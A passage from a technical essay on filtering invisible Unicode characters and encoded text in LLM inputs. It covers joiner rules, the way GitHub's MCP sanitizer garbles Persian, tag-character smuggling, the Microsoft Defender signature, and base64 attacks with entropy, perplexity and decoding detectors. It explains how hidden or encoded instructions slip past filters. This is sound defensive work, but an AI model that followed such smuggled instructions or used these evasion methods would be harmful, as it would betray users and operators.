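| A1 | `$LJ $T* ZWNJ $RJ` | ZWNJ may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect |
| A2 | `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWNJ $M₁* $L` | ZWNJ may follow a virama when another letter comes next |
| B | `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWJ (?!$D)` | ZWJ may follow a virama unless a dependent vowel sign comes next |

In condition A1, `$LJ` is a letter that can connect to the next one, and `$RJ` is a letter that can connect to the previous one. `$T` is a character that doesn't interrupt a connection, such as one of the small vowel signs of Arabic. An asterisk means "zero or more".

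The Persian for "a letter", meaning one sent by post, meets this condition. Its ZWNJ stands between the letters heh and alef. Heh can connect to the next letter and alef to the previous one, so without the ZWNJ they would join and the word would become "names of". The Persian for "update" likewise becomes the name Behrooz without its ZWNJ.

If a programmer accidentally types a second ZWNJ later in "update", between the letters waw and zeh, the condition is not met because waw never connects to the letter after it. A ZWNJ inside the English word "version" also fails the condition, because Latin letters don't connect in this way. A filter that applied A1 would therefore catch a ZWNJ inside "funding", where the loan scammers put a tag space.

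Conditions A2 and B apply to scripts such as Malayalam and Sinhala, whose consonants include a vowel unless a sign called a virama (`$V`) removes it. The virama often makes the consonant merge with the next one into a combined shape. In the patterns, `$L` is any letter, `$M` is a mark that takes up no space of its own, and `$M₁` is a narrower set of such marks. `$D` is a vowel sign that attaches to a consonant, and `(?!$D)` means the next character must not be a vowel sign of this kind.

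The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" shows why a ZWNJ may follow a virama. It contains the consonant ka twice, each time with a virama. The first ka needs a ZWNJ to stay separate from the next consonant, while the second has none because it should merge. A filter that deleted the ZWNJ would misspell the word, and a program that added one after every virama would stop the second ka from merging.

The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka uses a ZWJ, an invisible character, to form the combined shape in "Sri". According to the Unicode Consortium, the name is still legible without the space between the words, but removing the ZWJ gives "Sri" an unacceptable appearance.

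### What the conditions miss

The Consortium acknowledges that the conditions reduce visual confusion but do not prevent it. Tamil uses a joiner in only one sequence, but its letters and virama fit the general patterns, so most of the Tamil sequences that the conditions allow look the same with and without the joiner. The Consortium suggests that software for Tamil reject every joiner sequence except the one Tamil uses.

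The conditions also exclude some honest uses, because the Consortium designed them for the everyday words that people put in identifiers. For example, a textbook may show the connected form of a letter by itself. Writers can produce this form in Arabic script with a ZWJ, but condition B requires a virama, which Arabic doesn't have. LibreOffice's list of joiner-related bugs includes German and English among the languages that use joiners. A German typesetter may put a ZWNJ between the f and the l of "Auflage" (edition) to stop them merging into a single shape. A1 would reject that ZWNJ, although the word would still be readable without it. ZWJ also joins the parts of many emoji, so a filter needs a separate rule for those.

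An attacker could still place a ZWNJ between two connecting letters of a Persian phrase. The ZWNJ would meet condition A1, and a search for the phrase would fail. The break would be visible, but many readers would understand the word. A filter can handle this as it does look-alike letters, by searching a copy of the text without joiners.

The conditions are more effective against long hidden messages because each joiner needs a suitable letter or mark immediately before it, which rules out a row of joiners. Someone could still encode a little information by including a joiner in some permitted positions and omitting it in others.

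### From deletion to context rules

Under IDNA2003, the original 2003 standard for international domain names, software deleted joiners and certain other characters from each name before looking it up. Hoffman's draft of the procedure titles this step "Commonly mapped to nothing". The Persian for "a letter" and "names of" therefore led to the same address. This prevented people from using a joiner to imitate another site, but also from registering the two words as separate names.

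IDNA2008 replaced the deletion with context rules. These rules, set out in the internet standard RFC 5892, allow a ZWNJ between two connecting letters or after a virama, and a ZWJ after a virama. The UTS 39 conditions are slightly stricter. A1 does not allow vowel signs immediately after the ZWNJ, and A2 and B check more of the surrounding text than the virama alone, so any name that meets the UTS 39 conditions also satisfies the IDNA2008 joiner rules. Organizations that sell domain names can add their own restrictions.

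In Unicode 15, released in 2022, the Unicode Consortium removed both joiners from the characters that its standard profile allows in identifiers, citing effects on usability and security. A developer who wants to keep them must declare the exception and apply the context rules A1, A2 and B. The Consortium recommends this exception for programming languages because some major human languages need the joiners.

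The Unicode Consortium points out that joiners are rare, so software seldom has to run the patterns that check them. Speed is therefore not a strong argument for banning them.

### Two deletions that went wrong

Developers often learn of the problem only after users complain. In April 2019, JOSM, a program for editing the online map OpenStreetMap, began to flag every ZWNJ as a "non-printing character". Claudius reported in *False positive "Tag value contains non-printing character" for Persian script* that JOSM flagged the ZWNJ in the name of Manjilabad, a place in Iran. The program also offered an automatic correction that deleted the ZWNJ, after which the entry's link to Persian Wikipedia led to an empty page. One developer who compared the old and new links at first thought both opened the same page.

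A Persian speaker in the discussion explained that a ZWNJ belongs only between two letters that can join. It is an error when doubled, at the start or end of a word, next to a space, or after one of the seven letters that never connect to the next letter. This rule is close to condition A1. The speaker also said that Persian users normally type the character with Shift and the space bar, so it can easily end up next to a space by mistake. A filter that rejected every message with a misplaced ZWNJ would therefore block messages with honest typing errors. It could delete only the misplaced ZWNJ instead, because the character usually has no visible effect there.

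The developer who had confused the two links saw no way to handle the special cases of hundreds of languages. The program's maintainers settled on a simple check for joiners at the start or end of the text. In *Detect invalid usage of ZWNJ/ZWJ characters*, Don-vip proposed looking for other misplaced joiners later.

WordPress, a program for publishing websites, had a more serious problem. In November 2021, *Changeset 51984* (johnjamesjacoby, 2021) changed how it creates web addresses from page titles. To keep the long codes for invisible characters out of addresses, the change replaced those with a width with hyphens and removed those without one. After version 5.9 included this change, editing an existing page removed the ZWNJ from its address and broke old links. In *Automatic removal of "Zero-width non-joiner" in URL*, man4toman reported that this had harmed many sites.

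Using machine translation, a commenter found that the deletion turned the Persian for "word" into "cabbages". Another developer said the deletion was close to "tampering" with the user's content and suggested undoing most of the change. The developers instead postponed a fix to an unspecified future version.

One Persian user, behzadian, asked WordPress to leave the ZWNJ out of addresses because the resulting codes were ugly. In the same request, *Do not use ZWNJ and ZWJ in post name (slug and url)*, behzadian explained that simply deleting it from the word for "text messages" produces incorrect Persian.

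### How GitHub's sanitizer changes a Persian word

AI developers have made similar choices. GitHub runs a server that gives AI models access to its site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Before passing the text of bug reports and proposed code changes to a model, the server removes invisible characters and cleans up HTML. GitHub turned this filter on by default to protect users against prompt injection.

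The original request for the filter had a narrower purpose. SamMorrowDrums wanted any attempted injection to be visible to a person checking the agent's work, and acknowledged that this wouldn't prevent the attempts. A ZWNJ in a correctly spelled Persian word doesn't hide anything from that person.

In a copy of the source code from February 2026, available on Glama, the filter goes through the text one character at a time and deletes everything on a fixed list:

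| Characters | Code points |
|---|---|
| ZWNJ | U+200C |
| Left-to-right and right-to-left marks | U+200E, U+200F |
| Embeddings, overrides and their closing character | U+202A to U+202E |
| Isolates and their closing character | U+2066 to U+2069 |
| Tag characters | U+E0001, U+E0020 to U+E007F |
| Other spaces, hyphens and invisible characters | U+00AD, U+180E, U+200B, U+2060 to U+2064, U+FEFF |

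If an Iranian programmer reported a bug in an app for writing letters, that version would change the Persian for "a letter" as follows:

| Stage | Code points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 0646 0627 0645 0647 200C 0627 06CC | "a letter" |
| After the filter | 0646 0627 0645 0647 0627 06CC | "names of" |

The model would receive a correctly spelled Persian word with the wrong meaning, and nothing would indicate that a character was missing. It might still guess the intended meaning from the rest of the report. But if it copied the word into a reply or file, it would also copy the error.

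The same filter would misspell the Malayalam "eyewitness". It would leave the Sinhala "Sri Lanka" unchanged, because ZWJ is not on the list. The list also omits U+061C, the Arabic letter mark, although it includes the two other direction marks. ZWJ can split an English word just as ZWNJ can, but the filter would leave it there while removing ZWNJ from words that need it.

GitHub's tests for the filter, also on Glama, contain no Persian, Arabic or Malayalam text, so they would not reveal the damage. They check that the filter removes a ZWNJ between "Hello" and "World" and at the ends of lines, and that it preserves Chinese characters, Greek letters and an emoji.

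Other AI tools are just as strict. Zscaler, a security company, removes both joiners and all nine stateful bidi controls from every result that its MCP server sends to a model. LangChain's *sanitize control chars* describes a function in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. The function deletes invisible characters classed as dangerous, then replaces any remaining format characters with spaces. It is intended for untrusted material such as error messages and configuration files. Persian prose is probably uncommon there, so the function would do more harm if a developer used it on emails.

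GitHub could adopt condition A1 and still get the results its tests expect for whole strings. A1 would reject every ZWNJ in those strings, because each one is next to Latin letters, punctuation or other invisible characters, or at the end of a line. A1 would keep the ZWNJ in "a letter". The main obstacle is that the function that decides what to delete receives only one character at a time. To apply a context rule, it would also need the surrounding text.

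## Emoji sequences and invisible tag characters

Joiners also link the code points in many emoji, so that software displays each sequence as one picture. The Unicode Consortium defines these sequences in Unicode Technical Standard 51 (UTS 51), which reached version 18.0 in September 2026.

### How several code points make one emoji

Some emoji include a variation selector, an invisible character that chooses between versions of the character before it. Adding U+FE0F after the pencil, U+270F, selects a coloured picture, and adding U+FE0E selects a plain shape.

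Five other characters, U+1F3FB to U+1F3FF, set the skin tone of the person or hand emoji before them. They appear as colour swatches when used alone, so they are of little use for hiding text.

A zero-width joiner (ZWJ) merges separate emoji into one picture. For example, a cat, a ZWJ and a black square make a black cat. The male detective emoji is a detective and a male sign, each followed by a variation selector, with a ZWJ between the two halves, so three of its five code points are invisible.

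Tag characters come after an emoji and spell out a code for a variant of it. The Unicode Consortium recommends only three of these sequences for general use: the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Most national flags instead use a pair of special characters that stand for letters, such as U and S for the American flag.

The emoji for a family of two adults and two children has seven code points, and so does the flag of Wales:

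| Position | Family | Flag of Wales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+1F9D1, adult | U+1F3F4, black flag |
| 2 | U+200D, ZWJ | U+E0067, tag g |
| 3 | U+1F9D1, adult | U+E0062, tag b |
| 4 | U+200D, ZWJ | U+E0077, tag w |
| 5 | U+1F9D2, child | U+E006C, tag l |
| 6 | U+200D, ZWJ | U+E0073, tag s |
| 7 | U+1F9D2, child | U+E007F, cancel tag |

The tag letters combine "gb", the code for the United Kingdom, with "wls" for Wales. The cancel tag ends the sequence.

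If a filter deletes the invisible characters, the family emoji becomes four separate people. A reader or a model can still guess what the sender meant, and the Unicode Consortium advises vendors to create a ZWJ sequence only if its separate parts would also make sense. The Welsh flag becomes a plain black flag, and nothing in the remaining text refers to Wales. Deleting ZWJs affects many more emoji than deleting tag characters, but it usually removes less of each one's meaning.

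Variation selectors can also specify a particular form of a Mongolian or Chinese character, which writers sometimes need. The Unicode Consortium has defined 1,002 sequences that use selectors to preserve forms of Chinese characters that normalization would otherwise replace with more standard ones. A filter that deletes selectors would erase these distinctions.

### Why these characters can carry hidden text

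Tag characters duplicate the letters, digits and punctuation of ASCII, the basic character set for English text. To get a tag character's code point, add hexadecimal E0000 to that of the ordinary character, so w is U+0077 and its tag version is U+E0077. Someone can write a whole English sentence in tag characters, and most software will display nothing. A program can recover the sentence by subtracting E0000 from each code point.

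According to the Unicode Consortium, tag characters were originally meant to label the language of plain text. The Consortium gave them separate code points so software could easily recognize or ignore them. The labels proved complicated and unnecessary, and the Consortium deprecated the characters in Unicode 5.1. It later restored all but one of them and, in version 9.0, gave them their present role in emoji.

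In January 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could read instructions written in tag characters, according to the network equipment company Cisco. Cisco attributes this to the tokenizer, which separates the tag part of each character from the original letter, so the model can reassemble the text. Graves (2026) examined 8,308 outputs from five models in *Reverse CAPTCHA* and found that the models followed invisible instructions at most 1.1 percent of the time without tools or hints about the encoding, but up to 100 percent of the time with both.

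A series of variation selectors or joiners can also encode text, but these characters don't correspond to particular letters, so the reader needs to know the sender's code.

NFKC leaves tag characters in place because it replaces only characters that have a decomposition mapping, a Unicode data entry that specifies their replacement. The wide w used in East Asian typesetting maps to the ordinary w, but the tag character for w has no mapping, even though Unicode names it after the same letter. Future versions of NFKC will not change this, because Unicode's stability policy requires existing characters to normalize the same way in all later versions.

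### The Microsoft Defender signature

Microsoft's researchers wrote their rule for tag characters while working on prompt injection protection for Defender for Office 365, the company's email security product. They called it a hunting signature, a rule for finding messages worth investigating. The first version matched any code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F, so it also matched the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales until the researchers exempted them.

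Most of the remaining matches were harmless too. They came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. This steady background served as a baseline, so a sudden rise would point to an attack.

The daily total rose from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million on Monday, February 9, 2026, and later reached 2.37 million. A chart caption in Microsoft's account gives a lower baseline, in the low thousands through February 8. The caption also describes the increase as roughly a hundredfold, which fits 21,000 better than the lower baseline.

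Most of the new matches were the loan emails, and the researchers found no hidden instructions in the ones they sampled. Spammers had long used other invisible characters to split words. The researchers suggest that tag characters became an attractive alternative because they had recently become well known in AI security, and that some filters might not yet handle them.

On the first day, the messages came from 148 domains with finance-themed names. The names of the 20 busiest domains were built from 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service, whose good reputation may have made the messages look more trustworthy. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system classified a message the same way with or without the invisible characters, and treated heavy use of them as suspicious.

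The campaign ran almost entirely on weekdays. By late March its weekday volume had fallen by about 80 percent, and the high-volume use of tag characters ended after May 15. The senders were active before they adopted the characters and after they stopped using them, so a filter that relied on the tag signature would have missed those earlier and later messages.

Other protections, including classifiers trained on spam and phishing, flagged over 99 percent of the messages that matched the tag signature. On a day with 1.3 million matches, the signature could therefore have caught at most about 13,000 messages that the other protections missed. Defender can also take a picture of a message and read the words from it, which recovers "funding" no matter what invisible characters the word contains.

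### How a rule can be mostly wrong one day and mostly right the next

The precision of a rule is the share of its matches that are hostile:

precision = hostile matches / (hostile matches + honest matches)

The signature's precision was below 50 percent before February 9, since Microsoft describes most of the matches as benign. Its precision on February 9 can only be estimated, because Microsoft does not say how many honest messages matched that day. The estimates below assume 1.3 million total matches and count all those that were not honest messages as hostile.

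| Assumption about honest matches on February 9 | Honest matches | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the caption's baseline, taken as 3,000 | 3,000 | 99.8% |
| Equal to the February 8 total in the text | 21,000 | 98.4% |
| Every match from outside the campaign's domains, taken as 4% | 52,000 | 96% |

The third estimate, the most cautious of the three, uses Microsoft's finding that finance-themed domains accounted for about 96 percent of the volume the signature flagged. The other two rely on a baseline from before the Monday, and there may have been more honest matches on a working day than on a Sunday. But even if honest matches had risen tenfold, to 210,000, the precision would have been about 84 percent.

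The rule was the same on both days, but its precision rose because the base rate of hostile messages with tag characters rose. Its precision probably fell again each weekend, when the campaign paused but the gateways and mailbox providers presumably kept running. A developer might have discarded the rule after testing it on a Sunday, or let it reject messages automatically after testing it on a Monday. The developer could instead send every match to a stricter check, which would do little harm on a quiet day and still help during an attack.

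These estimates count the loan emails as correct matches because they were phishing. But the researchers wrote the signature to find instructions hidden from people, and by that standard, nearly every message it flagged on February 9 may have been a false positive.

### Accepting only listed sequences

A context rule for emoji can accept an invisible character only when it belongs to a sequence that Unicode has published. The Unicode Consortium and its related databases provide the lists as data files:

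| Use of the invisible character | Published list |
|---|---|
| Variation selectors for emoji | `emoji-variation-sequences.txt` |
| Variation selectors for other characters | `StandardizedVariants.txt` and the Ideographic Variation Database |
| ZWJ in emoji | `emoji-zwj-sequences.txt` |
| Tag characters in flags | `emoji-sequences.txt` |

Another file, `emoji-test.txt`, includes versions of emoji that lack some of their variation selectors. A filter should accept these too, because some software produces them. It could apply the rule as follows:

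1. Find every sequence in the text that exactly matches a list, trying the longest ones first.
2. Accept the invisible characters inside those sequences.
3. Check any remaining joiners against the conditions for written languages.
4. Treat any remaining tag character or variation selector as stray.

The first step starts with the longest emoji sequences because some contain shorter ones. For example, the emoji for a family of four begins with the same code points as the emoji for a family of two adults and one child.

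The exemption should apply only to the sequence. If a filter skipped every message containing a Welsh flag, an attacker could add the flag and hide text elsewhere in the message.

UTS 51 also contains a short pattern for finding possible emoji quickly. The pattern accepts any number of tag characters between an emoji and a cancel tag, so a filter that used it alone would accept a whole hidden sentence. The Unicode Consortium explains that the pattern matches more than real emoji and that software should check the results.

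The Consortium also distinguishes recommended tag sequences from merely valid ones. A valid flag sequence starts with the black flag, spells a recognized region code in tag digits and lowercase tag letters, and ends with a cancel tag. It can have at most 32 code points in total. California, Ontario and Normandy have valid flag sequences, but the Consortium does not recommend them for general use and expects few vendors to support them.

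A filter that accepted only the three recommended flags would treat California's as suspect. This would probably affect few people. But an operator could accept all valid flags at little extra risk, because an attacker could then choose only among real region codes, each with a visible black flag in front of it.

A stray tag character is stronger evidence of an attack than a stray variation selector, because ordinary software can leave a selector where it has no effect. For example, the emoji for a circled capital M includes a variation selector. Converting the text to lower case replaces the M with a different character, for which the selector has no defined effect. Some older emoji also have a selector before the skin tone, where it does not belong. A filter could ignore or delete a single stray selector. Several in a row are more suspicious, because a valid variation sequence has exactly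 one selector after a visible character.

Cisco offers a rule that needs no lists. It flags text with more than ten tag characters, on the assumption that real hidden instructions are longer. One Welsh flag contains six and would pass. But the rule would flag an honest email about a rugby match that included both the Welsh and English flags, which contain twelve in total. It could also miss some of the loan emails, because an email with one tag space in each of a few words would pass.

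### Keeping the lists up to date

The Unicode Consortium usually adds emoji once a year. Its September 2025 release contained 163 new ones, according to Emojipedia's *What's New In Unicode 17.0* (2025). Until the operator adds a new ZWJ sequence to the filter's lists, the filter will treat its joiner as stray. An emoji with only one code point needs no entry, because it contains no invisible characters.

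Operators who update their filters' lists with each September release should be ready before most people can send the new emoji. The public review described in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji 18.0 Alpha Repertoire* closed on March 31, 2026, and the release followed on September 15. Emojipedia's *the most anticipated emoji of 2026 is* (2026) predicted that most users would not get the new emoji until early 2027.

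Even a regularly updated list of allowed sequences will miss some ZWJ sequences in honest content, because vendors can support combinations that the Unicode Consortium does not recommend. An unlisted sequence is also poor evidence of an attack, since each ZWJ needs a visible emoji on either side. A filter could accept any ZWJ between two emoji and use strict lists only for tag characters. Deleting the ZWJ would show the reader separate emoji, but rejecting the message would do much more harm.

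The tag list needs almost no upkeep. It has contained the same three flags since Emoji 5.0 in 2017.

### The cost of losing three flags

A developer can also delete all tag characters and accept the loss of the flags that use them. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, provides code for this and advises repeating the deletion in Java, where a single pass can create new tag characters. AWS acknowledges that some flags will turn into plain black ones, but says this doesn't affect most business-critical operations.

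An assistant can probably process the café owner's emailed coffee order to a supplier in Cardiff without knowing which flag came at the end. But if someone writes a football score using only the flags of England and Wales, deleting the tag characters leaves two identical black flags, and a model cannot tell who won. The loss also affects only people who use the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, since the French and American flags contain no tag characters.

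Rejecting a whole message loses more legitimate content than deleting its tag characters. AWS describes a setting in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, its tool for screening model inputs and outputs, that blocks any prompt containing tag characters instead of cleaning it. A café owner could lose a whole order because it included a flag emoji that contains these characters. AWS tells developers to test the setting for false positives on the traffic they expect.

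Deletion is simpler because a function that examines one character at a time, like GitHub's, can delete tag characters but cannot recognize a flag. However, recognizing the three flags requires only three fixed strings. Graves similarly advises filters to target the patterns attackers use instead of deleting whole classes of invisible characters.

A filter could also replace each flag with its name before deleting the remaining tag characters. Unicode publishes a short name for every emoji, which screen readers can speak. For the Welsh flag, the model would receive the word "Wales" and no invisible characters, but the flag would be missing if the assistant quoted the message.

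## Base64 and other encodings

Attackers can hide a message with invisible tag characters, or they can encode it in visible ones. Base64 turns any data into ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. For example, the word "café" becomes "Y2Fmw6k=".

### How base64 works

The standard description is Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*. Base64 has 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the digits, + and /. Each stands for a number from 0 to 63, which takes six bits. Three bytes contain 24 bits, so they fit exactly into four characters:

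| Step | Result for "foo" |
|---|---|
| Three bytes | 01100110 01101111 01101111 |
| The same bits in groups of six | 011001 100110 111101 101111 |
| The groups as numbers | 25, 38, 61, 47 |
| Base64 characters | Zm9v |

If the last group has only one or two bytes, the encoder fills the gap with equals signs, so "fo" becomes "Zm8=". A variant called base64url replaces + and / with a hyphen and an underscore, because a slash can cause problems in file names and web addresses.

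Hexadecimal, or hex, writes each byte as two characters, so "foo" becomes 666F6F. URL encoding puts a percent sign before the hex digits, which turns a space into %20. Base64 makes data a third longer, hex doubles its length, and URL encoding replaces each byte it changes with three characters.

Anyone can reverse these encodings without a key. Josefsson warns that people have revealed passwords by sharing technical records in which the password was only encoded.

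### Where honest content needs encodings

Email was designed for short lines of ASCII text, so mail programs convert attachments to base64, and often messages in languages such as Russian or Japanese too. Web developers use base64 to place small images directly in a page's code. Websites prove their identity with certificates, which are often saved and shared as text files with base64 between two labelled lines.

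Many websites recognize a signed-in user by an access token. One common kind, the JSON Web Token, has three base64url-encoded parts separated by dots. Programmers paste these tokens into bug reports, and other encoded strings into code samples and questions.

Hex appears in colour codes and in the fingerprints that people use to check downloaded files. URL encoding appears in links that contain non-English words. The Russian word for sugar, сахар, becomes %D1%81%D0%B0%D1%85%D0%B0%D1%80.

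Some users need a model to work on encoded text. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests how well models extract evidence from malicious scripts, which often contain base64, hex and URL encoding. In some versions of the test, the model has decoding tools and must use them instead of guessing. A filter that removed encoded strings would make this work impossible.

### Why a filter misses what a model can read

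A filter that searches for a phrase will not find it in base64, because encoding changes the characters. Adding the encoded phrase to the filter's list helps only a little, because base64 encodes text three bytes at a time and the result depends on where the phrase falls in those groups. For example, "foo" becomes "Zm9v", but with a space in front it becomes "IGZvbw==".

AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives a harmless example. An operator forbids an assistant to discuss Amazon's stock. A user writes the company's name in base64 and asks for its stock symbol in base64 too. A topic filter might miss both the question and the answer.

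In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave encoded messages to three of the smaller current models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model recovered at least 86 of 87 base64 messages and 53 of 56 hex messages. The researchers told the models which encoding to expect, but an attacker can do that too.

A model that can decode an instruction won't necessarily follow it. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) describes a defence in which the application itself converts untrusted text to base64. The model can still use the information in the text, but the encoding separates the text so clearly from the user's request that the model is unlikely to obey instructions inside it. This suggests that an encoded string is most dangerous when the plain text around it asks the model to decode it and act on the result.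 The defence makes models noticeably worse at some tasks, such as answering mathematical questions.

### Four ways to respond

| Response | Procedure | Main cost | Honest content it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban long encoded strings | Refuse or delete any string of encoding characters above a set length | Very little computing | Attachments, certificates, file fingerprints |
| Flag by randomness or perplexity | Score how evenly a string mixes characters, or how badly a language model predicts it | Little for randomness, a model run for perplexity | Tokens, code, text in some languages |
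| Allow by declared type and field | Accept encoded data only where a format announces it | Software to read each format | Encoded strings pasted into prose |
| Decode and inspect | Decode a copy and apply the other rules to the result | More software, with limits on size and nesting | Mostly quoted attacks and text that the other rules wrongly flag |

The length of a base64 string is a poor guide to whether it hides an attack. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (2025) describes a filter that looks for base64 above a minimum length, to spare legitimate strings. A hidden sentence of 45 letters and spaces needs only 60 characters of base64, while a 100,000-byte photo needs about 133,000, and a common type of file fingerprint has 64 hex characters. A minimum low enough to catch the sentence would also catch the photo and the fingerprint.

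### Measuring randomness

Some filters measure the Shannon entropy of a string, which is high when the string contains many different characters in similar proportions:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of characters in the string that are c. The maximum entropy is 6 bits per character for the base64 alphabet and 4 for hex.

Secret scanners, which search code for leaked passwords and keys, use this measure because keys are usually random. The default threshold in *SecretSifter* (2026) is 3.5. A string of 11 characters or fewer can't reach that score, even if all its characters are different. The English word "uncopyrightable" has 15 different letters and scores 3.9.

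Entropy therefore needs to be combined with context. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that, in the compressed code of live websites, entropy alone also flags file names, embedded images and parts of ordinary software libraries. Requiring a nearby label such as "apiKey" or "clientSecret" removes many of these false alarms. SecretSifter also ignores a list of harmless look-alikes.

*TENET* (2026), a study of small apps inside the messaging service Telegram, tested its entropy threshold on 100 genuine secrets and 100 harmless strings. The threshold removed 91 percent of false positives and kept 98 percent of true matches, but results can change on other material. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) compared three scanners and found that their ranking by false positives on artificial examples reversed on 292,527 lines of real code.

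These methods are less useful against prompt injection. Leaked keys often have identifying labels, which hidden instructions don't need. A harmless photo and a malicious sentence can both have high entropy in base64, so the score can't be used to determine what either contains.

### Perplexity filters and their successors

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

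log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones.

Researchers first used perplexity against gibberish suffixes, strings of unrelated words and symbols that a program optimized to make a model answer a forbidden request. The filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) caught almost all of them, but it also flagged about 6 percent of honest prompts when it scored each prompt as a whole, and 9 percent when it scored short stretches separately.

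Attackers then developed fluent suffixes, and perplexity became much less useful. In Google's tests for *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a filter set to flag 1 percent of honest emails caught 69 to 75 percent of gibberish attacks and none of the fluent ones. Google also warned of false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are hard to predict. The perplexity filter in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) flagged none of 3,000 trials of fluent attacks, 346 of which succeeded.

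Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change within the prompt instead. Their detector measures how uncertain the model is about each next token and compares this with its usual uncertainty in the application's fixed instructions. It then keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

Zₜ is positive when the model is more uncertain than usual and negative when it is less. A brief rise in uncertainty soon cancels out, but a long one pushes the total over the alarm threshold. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.88 with LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.46 for ordinary perplexity. The honest prompts came from two collections of questions and instructions, which presumably contain few certificates. A pasted certificate might cause the same long rise as an attack.

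*Jailbreak Protection* describes two perplexity rules that NVIDIA still offers in its NeMo Guardrails software. The first divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high results. It detected 31 percent of attacks in NVIDIA's data and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of other prompts. Base64 is hard to predict, so it has high perplexity, which lowers the result and makes this rule poorly suited to finding it.

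The second rule flags high perplexity at the beginning or end of a prompt. It caught 49 of 50 gibberish attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04 percent. But it examines only text with more than 20 words separated by spaces, so it would skip a message that is one long encoded string. NVIDIA warns that both rules make significantly more errors on code and non-English text. The check took about 0.1 seconds on average with a graphics processor and 2 seconds without one.

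*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) presents a test for encoded text that takes less compute, based on the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but build unfamiliar strings from short ones. In one example, 613 characters of English took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. A threshold between 2.7 and 2.9 separated base64 from English prompts with 99.4 to 99.8 percent accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. Perplexity alone did not separate them clearly.

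That accuracy measures how well the test recognizes encoding, not hostile intent, so the test would presumably flag a certificate as readily as a hidden instruction. The honest prompts were in English, and the test was much less accurate on Chinese and Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using a second tokenizer to identify such text first.

### Using the declared type and field

Many formats mark where encoded data appears. Each part of an email has a label giving its type and encoding, an image embedded in a web page starts with text such as `data:image/png;base64`, and a certificate saved as text has a line marking its start. A filter can accept encoded data in these places and treat it as unusual elsewhere.

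Suppose the café owner in Cardiff attaches a photo of the menu to an email. Software can read the label, decode the attachment, confirm that it is an image, and then keep the base64 out of the text the model receives. If the body of the email is in base64 because it contains Welsh or Russian text, the software can decode it before the filter applies its usual rules.

The filter has to check each label, because an attacker can label a hidden sentence as an image. It should also keep the model from reading any encoded data the filter skipped. This approach handles most email well, but it doesn't cover cases where a programmer pastes a token into a sentence or a student asks what a base64 string means.

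### Decode and inspect, step by step

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) includes an honest request to decode a base64 message, which turns out to be "Hello World". The list pairs it with a similar request in which the encoded text is an attack. A filter can distinguish them only by decoding the strings, which it can do in five steps:

1. Find strings that could be encoded.
2. Decode a copy of each one.
3. Check whether the result is valid text or a known type of file.
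4. Apply the filter's other rules to any text it finds.
5. Repeat if the result contains more encoded data, up to a fixed limit.

The search in step 1 should cover both base64 alphabets, allow for line breaks, and accept strings without the final equals signs, which many programs leave out. Email wraps base64 at 76 characters, and certificates often wrap it at 64. The hyphen in base64url needs particular care. Mishra's scanner detected over 99.7 percent of credentials in ten kinds of surrounding code, but only 52 percent of those ending in a hyphen.

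In step 2, the filter and the program that later uses the data may apply different rules for what is valid. Josefsson's standard requires software to reject a string with characters outside the alphabet unless the format specifies otherwise, while the email standard requires software to ignore those characters. A filter that does not decode such a string may therefore miss text that a mail program would decode. Two different base64 strings can also produce the same bytes, so the filter should compare the decoded results.

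Step 3 removes most accidental matches. Any four-letter English word is valid base64, and some words are valid hex:

| String | Decoded as | Bytes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| word | Base64 | C2 8A DD | Not valid text |
| also | Base64 | 6A 5B 28 | j[( |
| facade | Hex | FA CA DE | Not valid text |
| Zm9v | Base64 | 66 6F 6F | foo |

The word "also" decodes from Base64 to printable characters, but longer strings rarely do so by chance. About one in 20 random four-character strings decodes entirely to printable ASCII, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 random 16-character strings. A filter could therefore ignore strings shorter than 16 characters, although it would miss encoded text of fewer than about 12 letters. Long order numbers need more caution because they can decode to printable text when read as hex, where any pair of digits from 20 to 79 is the code of a printable character.

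The text check should recognize all languages, or the filter will miss encoded Russian. To identify files, the filter should check more than the first few bytes, since anyone can copy the opening bytes of an image and put text after them. If the decoded result is neither text nor a recognizable file, the filter can usually leave the string alone.

Step 5 needs limits because an attacker can encode text several times. Honest links can also have two layers, since a sign-in link often contains the address of the page to open next. Each layer of base64 shrinks when decoded, but a compressed file can expand to many times its size. The filter should limit the number of layers and the total size, and send anything beyond those limits to a stricter check. It should also keep decoded text out of its logs so that staff can't read passwords that were encoded.

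### What the tests of decoding found

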